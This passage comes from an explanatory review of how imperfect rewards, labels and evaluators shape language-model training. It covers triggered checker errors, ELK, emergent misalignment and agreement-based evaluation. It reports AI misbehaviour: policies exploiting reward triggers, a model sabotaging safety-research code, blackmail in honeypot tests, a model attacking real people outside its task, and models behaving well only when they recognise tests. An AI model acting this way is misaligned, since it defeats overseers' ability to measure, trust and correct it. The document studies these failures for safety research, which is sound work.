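where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only slows this down. At $J = 0$ the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong.

Experiments mostly agree. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the checker's verdicts were reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when there were no errors. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though $J$ was 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if developers use a KL penalty or stop after a fixed amount of training.

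In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that have a trigger. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker they had altered to accept certain wrong answers. The models began at about 21% and 16% accuracy.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
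| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Any that contain "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any that contain "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The "python" models learned to write Python-like code and then make up its output, rather than simply adding the word to a normal solution. The "Certainly" models put the word at the start and usually went on to reason correctly. Since every answer with the word now earned full reward, the reward provided little signal for further improvement.

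To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues used 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared in the starting model's answers and whether the answers containing it were better or worse than the model's other answers to the same question. Phrases that were common and appeared in worse answers caused collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 13% of answers, and the policy trained with it ended up repeating the prompt, with an accuracy of 2%. Answers containing "Let me verify" were equally poor, but they made up only 6% of the total. The phrase disappeared before the policy could exploit it, and accuracy reached 89%.

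The effect also depended on how often the trigger worked. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. This is probably because a correct answer always earned 1, while a wrong answer with the trigger averaged 0.5. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, it caused a long delay but no lasting collapse.

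Measuring $J$ before training would not have revealed the danger. If the starting model rarely writes "python" in a wrong answer, the false-positive rate is low and $J$ is close to 1. Once nearly every answer contains the word, the checker accepts almost everything and $J$ is close to 0. The formula of Rad and colleagues gives the direction of learning at each moment, but the initial value of $J$ does not predict the outcome when the policy can change $J$.

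Regular false negatives do much less harm, because a policy earns more reward by avoiding them. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo evaded the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

Faults that nobody planted can have the same effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against an AI judge that tended to accept the opening words of a solution. Eventually 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs against an AI judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

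*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a more benign case, in which policies wrote programs and the checker ran too few tests. The share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow in any of three model families, and held-out accuracy did not get worse. But nearly half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a few tasks.

The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics tasks. None studied training on long, multi-step agent tasks.

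### Fresh labels, stronger penalties and better coverage

The most direct remedy is to label what the policy now produces and refit the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this process for four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model for the gold labels. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. After one round, policies that moved far from the starting model ended with negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies at the same distance had positive gold scores, and the gap between the learned and gold scores was much smaller.

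Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, as did restarting each round from the original model. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version generally failed to recover, even though the reward model had improved.

The gold labels in that experiment were correct by definition, but human evaluators who prefer flattery or cannot see a failed test will make the same errors on new responses. New labels also arrive after the policy has changed, so this remedy suits settings where a few mistakes in the meantime do little damage.

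Using a perfect checker only occasionally also has limits. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth training step was enough to prevent a plateau, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. The policies usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to responses that evaluators have checked. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations use this penalty as of 2026. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. In the example with the harmful response, $\beta = 0.5$ is the best value in the table, but a developer who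 sees only the learned reward would choose 0.1.

The penalty may also fail entirely when large errors are too common. If a response starts with probability $p$, making it frequent incurs a penalty of roughly $\beta\ln(1/p)$. If the reward model's errors grow faster than this as responses become rarer, then for any fixed $\beta$ some error will outweigh the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses this case, in which the errors are heavy-tailed.

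Capping the scores prevents this. If every learned score lies between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy can give a response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the starting model. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses such a limit to reduce the range of policies that the data must cover. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, so a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the starting model could rise to at most 2.2%. A thousand such responses could still together make up most of the output on prompts where ordinary answers score low.

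*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio of new to old probabilities, whereas the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that ratio. For a policy that gives a one-in-a-million response half the time, the KL divergence is about 6 and the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. The average ratio is also a common measure of coverage, and a higher average means that more labels are needed. With the chi-squared penalty, the labelled data need to cover only the good policy the developer hopes to find, rather than every policy that training could reach, as the KL penalty may require. However, the stronger penalty also suppresses answers better than anything the starting model normally writes, because those are rare too.

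Developers can also improve coverage by searching for errors before the policy finds them. In *Checking the Checkers*, a team searched for short strings that fooled an AI judge, then trained the judge to reject them. Across ten training runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that had occurred with the original judge. A new search then found other strings that fooled the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

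## Why the same labels allow different behaviour on unlabelled cases

Suppose every comparison a developer has collected pairs a correct response that cites a source with a wrong response that cites nothing. Evaluators choose the correct one 88% of the time. These labels are equally consistent with evaluators caring only about correctness and with evaluators caring only about citations, no matter how many of them the developer collects.

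Let a reward model give $u$ points for a correct answer and $v$ points for a citation. It predicts a preference of $\sigma(u+v)$ for every labelled pair, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest whenever $u+v=2$. The split between $u$ and $v$ matters only when a correct answer without a citation competes with a wrong answer that has one:

| Points for correctness | Points for a citation | Predicted preference in labelled pairs | Predicted preference for correct without citation over wrong with citation |
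|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 88% | 17% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All four models have the same empirical risk, and a held-out test containing only pairs like the labelled ones cannot distinguish between them. This is an example of underdetermination, in which many functions fit the labels equally well but differ on other cases. ERM provides no reason to choose one of these functions over another.

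The guarantees for new cases from the same source still hold. If one pair in 1,000 separates correctness from citations, the four models' error rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a policy trained against any of the last three models earns reward by adding citations to wrong answers, so such pairs become common.

### How training settles the choice

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how strongly the network represents the corresponding feature. If both weights start at zero and the network represents both features equally strongly, correctness and citations end up adding one point each to the score. If the network represents citations three times as strongly, their weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight also adds three times as much to the score. A citation then contributes nine times as much as correctness, which gives the model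 in the third row. That model picks the wrong answer 83% of the time, although no evaluator expressed a preference for it. This error is plausible because citations are much easier to detect than correctness.

A few comparisons that separate the two features would show which one evaluators care about. But the developer first has to think of citations as a possible cause, and the correct answers may also be longer or more formal than the wrong ones.

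Chance can also determine how a large network behaves on unlabelled cases. In 2020 McCoy, Min and Linzen reported training 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same labelled sentence pairs, changing only the random seed. On an ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

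*You Are What You Eat* (2025) draws on a theory of Bayesian learning in which a simple solution can beat a more accurate one. With $n$ labels, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL + \lambda\ln n$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ measures complexity. Suppose the simpler solution has a loss that is higher by 0.001 and a $\lambda$ that is lower by 10. It wins until there are about 117,000 labels, after which the more accurate solution takes over. If the two differ only on cases that never appear in the data, their losses are equal and more labels only strengthen the preference for the simpler one. The paper argues that human values are complex enough for many datasets to lead to simplistic and dangerous alternatives. Neural network training is not exact Bayesian inference, so the formula is better evidence for the direction of the effect than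 for its size.

Wen, Wu and colleagues report in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that, even within a single training run, language models often switch suddenly between general and shallow solutions, for instance between what is true and what merely sounds true.

### Telling the truth or predicting the evaluator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which the two coinciding features are the truth and what a human would believe. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The predictor's internal state may contain information that the video lacks, such as whether a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A second part, the reporter, reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still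 there?"

Humans label the answers in situations they understand, and two very different reporters fit those labels. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an honest answer. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. When the thief uses the picture to hide the theft from the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

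If people label 10,000 cases without mistakes, both the honest translator and the simulator have zero loss. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about a chatbot, saying that training on a flawless list of answers does not favour the truth over what the questioner thinks is true. If people misjudge 50 of the cases, the simulator still matches all 10,000 labels, but the translator disagrees with 50 and so has a higher loss.

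Christiano and colleagues proposed remedies and then looked for a plausible situation in which each would fail. Developers could give evaluators more time and AI assistance, so that they label more cases of tampering correctly. The reporter could then simulate an assisted human and fail only where that person would be fooled. Developers could also penalise complex reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than modelling a human, but the translation may be more complicated if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours. Penalising computing time may not help either, because translation may be slow and a rough simulation of a human may be fast. If developers ask many related questions and penalise contradictions, a simulator can still imitate a person who is consistently mistaken.

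The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses the remedy of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, whereas a translator's answer also depends on what actually happened. Suppose the video looks normal in 10,000 cases, the diamond is missing in 200 of them, and a well-informed person would estimate a 2% chance of theft. A reporter that simulates this person can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and say "missing" in 2% of cases. Its answers vary as much as the translator's, but it identifies only about four of the 200 thefts. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating, a simulator with this random step will still be simpler than a translator.

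These counterexamples rule out a worst-case guarantee by showing that a remedy can fail, but they do not show that it usually would. A network may well represent the truth in a form that is easy to read, in which case the honest reporter would be the simple one.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model trained to do one bad thing may learn only that, or it may become worse in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. They asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intended, and some recommended enslaving humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The eight questions produced misaligned answers unusually often,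 and on a wider set the rate was about 6%.

The labels' context made a large difference. When users in the training data asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model stayed well behaved. In another version, the training data contained insecure code only in conversations with a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a test without it would have missed them.

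Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes generally misaligned instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. They could produce the narrow model only by adding a KL penalty that kept its behaviour on other topics unchanged. Without the penalty, training produced the generally misaligned model, which reached a lower loss for the same amount of change to the weights and was less affected by small random disturbances. This fits the idea that training favours solutions that are simple for the network, even when a person would consider the narrow one more natural.

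Reward hacking can have similar effects. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat in coding environments taken from Claude's training. The model tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Ordinary RLHF on chat conversations made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, although the model kept cheating. As with the security class, the same behaviour generalised differently when the prompt gave an innocent reason for it.

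Good behaviour can also generalise from a few examples. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training on about 120 harmless examples was enough to reverse emergent misalignment in one of their models.

### Alignment training that stays near its examples

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model generalises from deliberately good examples. They used honeypots, test scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. In these, an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

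The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the bait. They then tried responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation, and finally a quite different dataset in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misalignment on honeypots |
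|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant also explains its values | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets look equally good on the honeypot figures alone, but the model trained on advice did best on a separate automated audit covering other kinds of misconduct. There was no such improvement from training on scenarios like the test, which Kutasov and colleagues consider risky because it removes the symptom a developer would have noticed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like these, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

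The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered most. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. A transcript in which the assistant declines to blackmail without explaining why fits both "avoid blackmail in stories like this" and "act ethically", whereas an explanation fits far fewer general rules. This interpretation is plausible, but the researchers say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

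The researchers think the original misconduct came from gaps in training coverage. Most of Claude 4's safety training was on chats without tools, so in agent scenarios the model may have fallen back on what it had learned about AI characters from pretraining text, including science fiction. Sonnet 4 did behave worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of this material was about the test scenarios. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

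OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for a related method. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it less aligned in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. The difference from Anthropic's results may be partly due to the later training, which was reinforcement learning for harmlessness in Anthropic's persistence test and general reasoning training in OpenAI's. The two studies also used different documents and models.

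Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successes reported in *Teaching Claude Why* therefore no longer fully describe even Anthropic's own experience. No one has a theory that would have predicted both that training on insecure code would make a model worse at almost everything and that training on thousands of examples of resisting temptation would barely help it resist slightly different temptations.

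Better search may find more methods that generalise. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to correct ten categories of failure, including privacy violations, and improved the target benchmarks in every category without reducing general ability. The honeypot results are a good reason to check such fixes on tests that were not used in the search.

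### Questions that evaluators cannot answer

Developers increasingly want models to do work that no available evaluator can judge reliably. Developers can either label easier questions and hope the model generalises to harder ones, or accept flawed labels on the hard questions and hope the model does better than the evaluator who supplied them.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the second approach in 2023, using a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the future AI. They measured the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

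$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

A student that scores 75%, with a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 90%, has recovered half the gap between teacher and ceiling. GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap on language tasks when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a loss term that encouraged the student to keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the teacher's raised this share to nearly 80%. On the comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward models, the tested task closest to learning from human feedback, simple training recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

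Why would a student ever be better than the labels it learned from? Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur gave an answer in 2024 for squared error. Let $t$ be the teacher's prediction, $s$ the student's and $g$ the correct value. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-g)^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(t-g)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(s-t)^2\big]$$

so the student improves on the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. If the teacher's squared error is 0.10 and the average squared difference between student and teacher is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

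The proof treats each function as a point, with distance given by the root-mean-square difference. The functions available to the student form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also available. This set contains the correct function but usually not the teacher. Training with unlimited labels moves the student to the point in the set nearest the teacher. At that point, the directions to the teacher and to the correct function are at least 90 degrees apart, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

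The student therefore corrects only errors that it cannot represent. If the teacher's errors follow no pattern the student can represent, the student's closest fit to the labels leaves them out. If the teacher always overrates long answers and the student can represent length, the student copies the error exactly. It then agrees with the teacher everywhere and is no more accurate. The theorem also requires the student to be the best possible fit to the teacher's labels, so disagreement caused by poor training is not evidence that the student has improved on the teacher.

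Burns and colleagues warned that a strong model may copy human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because it has already learned from pretraining how people judge. The strong model's training data may also have contained people's answers to the test questions, in which case the measured gains would overstate the gains to expect on questions nobody has answered.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) examines methods that train on easy labels or on no labels. Some of these methods prompt a model to classify a statement as true or false. Others use a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. One unsupervised probe is trained to find a direction in the activations that gives confident and opposite verdicts when the words "yes" and "no" follow the same claim. A direction that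 represents truth meets that condition, but so does one that represents "what a liberal would say".

Several of these methods do well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the data are clean and balanced. Canavan and colleagues used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and made the conditions harder in three ways.

The first test added features that were easy to detect but unrelated to the right answer. On statements by politicians, most methods picked up political leaning instead of truth, even though the prompt clearly asked about truth. On online comments, they picked up toxicity when the prompt asked about something else.

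Real failures are often rare, so the next experiments varied the balance of the training data. One task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones when 50%, 99% or all of the training examples were safe. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because they relied on features such as length, and they often got worse as the share of malicious examples fell.

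A final experiment mixed mathematics with political claims that have no agreed answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but many methods were at least as confident about the politics. One method, which repeatedly reused its own answers as examples, ended up marking every liberal claim as correct.

Combining easy labels with unsupervised training sometimes helped, as did combining several probes, but no technique was reliable on all three challenges. The study did not include fine-tuning or methods that use a weak model to train a strong one, and some of its datasets were artificial. Its most practical warning is that these methods can fail without developers noticing. Developers need them most where they have no correct answers, and without those answers they cannot check whether a probe has found truth or politics.

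### Models that recognise tests

Every example that a developer labels is one that somebody grades. If the model can tell graded cases from ungraded ones, "behave well" and "behave well only when somebody is grading" fit all the labels equally well. A held-out test does not separate them either, because its examples are also graded.

Models have become good at telling evaluations from real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

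For example, suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and mistakes only 10% of real uses for tests. It always behaves well when it detects a test, rightly or wrongly, and misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8%, but the true rate in real use is 18%.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for internal signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't estimate the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

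In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. Still, it shows that a current model can behave much better when told about a test, which earlier models mostly did not do.

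Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people outside the task. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test, because a model that behaves well only when observed would also behave well there.

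Evaluators can find out more by intervening inside the model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some of the tests. Such methods may become more necessary. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, which leaves evaluators less to read.

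## When agreement between evaluators is evidence that they are right

When nobody knows the correct answers, developers often ask several evaluators the same question and treat agreement as a sign that they are right. The oldest mathematical argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed majority votes between two options in 1785. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives his theorem in modern form. The theorem applies when every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other. If an odd number of people vote, the chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

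For three evaluators who are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three evaluators err independently and each is right with probability $p = 0.8$, their majority is right with probability 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. With nine such evaluators, the majority is right 98% of the time. If each evaluator is right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority less likely to be right, as with the labels that favoured agreeing with a user's false belief.

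A panel can easily fail the first condition on one kind of question. NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, part of the documentation for a software package, describes a test in which three older language models checked 281 worked arithmetic solutions, 237 of which contained mistakes. Gemini Pro detected 9% of the faulty solutions, a Mistral model 11% and GPT-4-Turbo 89%. The published counts imply that the majority verdict was right on 30% of all solutions, while GPT-4-Turbo alone was right on 83%. Current models are much better at arithmetic, but a majority vote will fail in the same way whenever most of the panel misses the same kind of mistake.

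### Independence once the right answer is known

Two good evaluators' verdicts are not independent in the ordinary sense. Both tend to say "yes" when the right answer is yes, so one verdict helps to predict the other. The argument for majority voting requires conditional independence, which means that once we know the right answer, knowing whether one evaluator erred doesn't help to predict whether another did.

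Keeping evaluators apart does not ensure this. They may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same wrong method. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyse a jury whose members never influence each other but all base their votes on what they saw in court. Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict in 90% of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is then right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, because a misreading of misleading evidence gives the right verdict by accident. Extra jurors help much less than they would if their errors were independent:

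| Number of jurors | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 83% | 82% |
| 9 | 94% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

Dietrich and List prove that the limit is the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors averages out mistakes in reading the evidence but cannot correct misleading evidence. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, no number of guilty votes could raise the probability of guilt above 90% in this example.

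Shared evidence makes jurors' errors dependent. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors all voted "not guilty". If the jurors' errors were independent, the eleventh would still have a 26% chance of being wrong. With shared evidence, the chance rises to 80%, because ten wrong votes make it almost certain that the evidence is misleading. Evaluators who read only a coding agent's report, and not the test log, are like the jurors who share evidence.

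If we consider each body of evidence separately, jurors' errors are independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires. But jurors who face misleading evidence are wrong more than half the time, which violates the theorem's other condition, competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and concludes that even a huge group can realistically be wrong.

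### Accuracy without an answer key

If evaluators' errors are conditionally independent, we can use their agreement to infer both the best answer to each question and each evaluator's accuracy, without any gold labels.

Take yes-or-no questions, half of them with the answer yes, and evaluators who are equally accurate on both kinds. Two evaluators with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

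$$a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

which rearranges to

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

One pair is not enough, since agreement of 68% fits two evaluators at 80% and also fits one at 90% with another at 72.5%. A third evaluator brings one more unknown accuracy but two more rates of agreement. Multiplying two of the equations and dividing by the third leaves only one unknown:

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

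If every pair agrees 68% of the time, each term on the right is 0.36, so $2p_1 - 1$ is either 0.6 or −0.6, and the accuracy is 80% or 20%. We can't tell which from the agreement rates, because reversing all the evaluators' answers would leave every rate unchanged. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell), which derives this solution, therefore assumes that evaluators do better than chance. The solution also works when evaluators differ in accuracy. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

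*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) points out that assuming equal accuracy on both kinds of question is restrictive. Suppose half the correct answers are yes, and three evaluators are always right on those questions but only 60% of the time when the answer is no. Their average accuracy is 80%, but any two of them agree 76% of the time, and from that the formula gives an accuracy of 86%.

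Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, avoid this by using the covariance of two evaluators' verdicts instead of their rate of agreement. With "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as −1, the covariance is

$$(2\pi_1-1)(2\pi_2-1)(1-b^2)$$

where $\pi$ is an evaluator's average of its accuracy on yes questions and its accuracy on no questions, and $b$ is the share of yes questions minus the share of no questions. In the example $b$ is zero and the covariance is 0.36, which gives the correct 80%. If $b$ is unknown, the factor $1-b^2$ is the same for every pair, so the covariances still rank the evaluators correctly. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, add how triples of evaluators vary together, which makes it possible to estimate the accuracies themselves.

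### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already given a more general method, which works with any number of evaluators and more than two possible answers. They developed it for medical records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response may be unavailable.

The method gives each evaluator $i$ a table of error rates $e_i(k \mid c)$, the probability of responding $k$ when the right answer is $c$. It then alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the tables:

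1. Guess the right answer to every question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each evaluator gives each response when the guessed answer is $c$. These counts fill in the error tables. Also count how common each answer is, which gives $q_c$.
3. Use the tables to work out how likely each answer is for each question. If evaluator $i$ responded $k_i$, Bayes' rule gives

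$$P(c \mid \text{responses}) \;\propto\; q_c \prod_i e_i(k_i \mid c)$$

4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, so that a question with a 70% chance of "yes" counts as 0.7 of a yes question. Stop when the numbers settle.

Multiplying the error rates in step 3 is correct only if the evaluators' errors are conditionally independent.

Suppose one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. When the best evaluator disagrees with the other two, it is right in 80% of cases, since 0.9 × 0.4² is four times 0.1 × 0.6². Majority voting therefore gets most of these questions wrong. The method can correct this without any gold labels. With unlimited questions and a majority vote as the first guess, it gives the best evaluator's answer a probability of only 31% in the first round, but this passes 50% in the sixth round and continues towards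 80%.

Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure. Each round fits the responses at least as well as the last, but Parisi and colleagues warn that the procedure can settle on a local optimum, especially if it starts from a poor majority vote. They recommend starting from a vote weighted by the evaluators' accuracies, as estimated from the covariances.

### Accurate about the wrong thing

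Now let three evaluators judge answers by how confident they sound. Each one follows this cue 80% of the time and slips independently otherwise. Any two of them agree when both follow the cue or both slip, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%. The formula again reports an accuracy of 80%, but this is accuracy about which answers sound confident. Their accuracy about the truth depends on how often the cue happens to point to the right answer:

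| Cue points to the right answer | Agreement of each pair | Reported accuracy | True accuracy | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 68% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 90% of the time | 68% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| 50% of the time | 68% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% of the time | 68% | 80% | 32% | 26% |

If the cue favours "yes" as often as the truth does, more data would not help, because every pattern of votes is exactly as common in one row as in another. Dawid–Skene fits the hidden variable that best explains the responses, which need not be the truth. Adding evaluators who follow the same cue would only make the method assign higher probability to the cue's answers.

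If evaluators don't influence each other, agreement above chance shows that their verdicts have a common cause. That cause could be the truth, but it could also be something else, such as confident wording, length, or a mistake in a text that they all learned from. A developer needs evidence other than the votes to favour the truth as the explanation. Even 100 gold labels would usually be enough to tell whether the evaluators are 80% or 50% accurate, provided that the labels come from questions on which one of these other causes might mislead them.

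Agreement on a precise answer is much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no verdict, unless many evaluators are likely to make the same mistake, such as misreading the question in the same way. If two independent evaluators are each right 80% of the time and agree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that they are right is 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%. If the answer is a number and each evaluator's errors are spread evenly over 100 wrong numbers, the two will rarely make the same mistake, and the probability that they are right when they agree is 99.9%.

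Some methods allow for dependent errors but need another assumption in place of independence. With three evaluators, there are seven unknown error rates (one for each evaluator, each pair and the whole group) but only four agreement rates to estimate them from. Platanios and colleagues choose the solution in which the errors are as independent as possible, and their estimates came within a few percentage points of the truth on two real datasets. But this rule would choose the false solution for the evaluators who follow confident wording, because their votes fit perfectly with independent errors and 80% accuracy.

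A shared wrong target is easier to detect when only some evaluators on a panel aim at it. Parisi and colleagues study this case and call such a group a "cartel". Covariances between honest evaluators depend on how accurately they track the truth, while covariances within the cartel depend on how accurately its members track their target, so the covariances show two separate patterns instead of one. Weighting votes by the stronger pattern can keep a small enough cartel from affecting the result, even if nobody knows who belongs to it.

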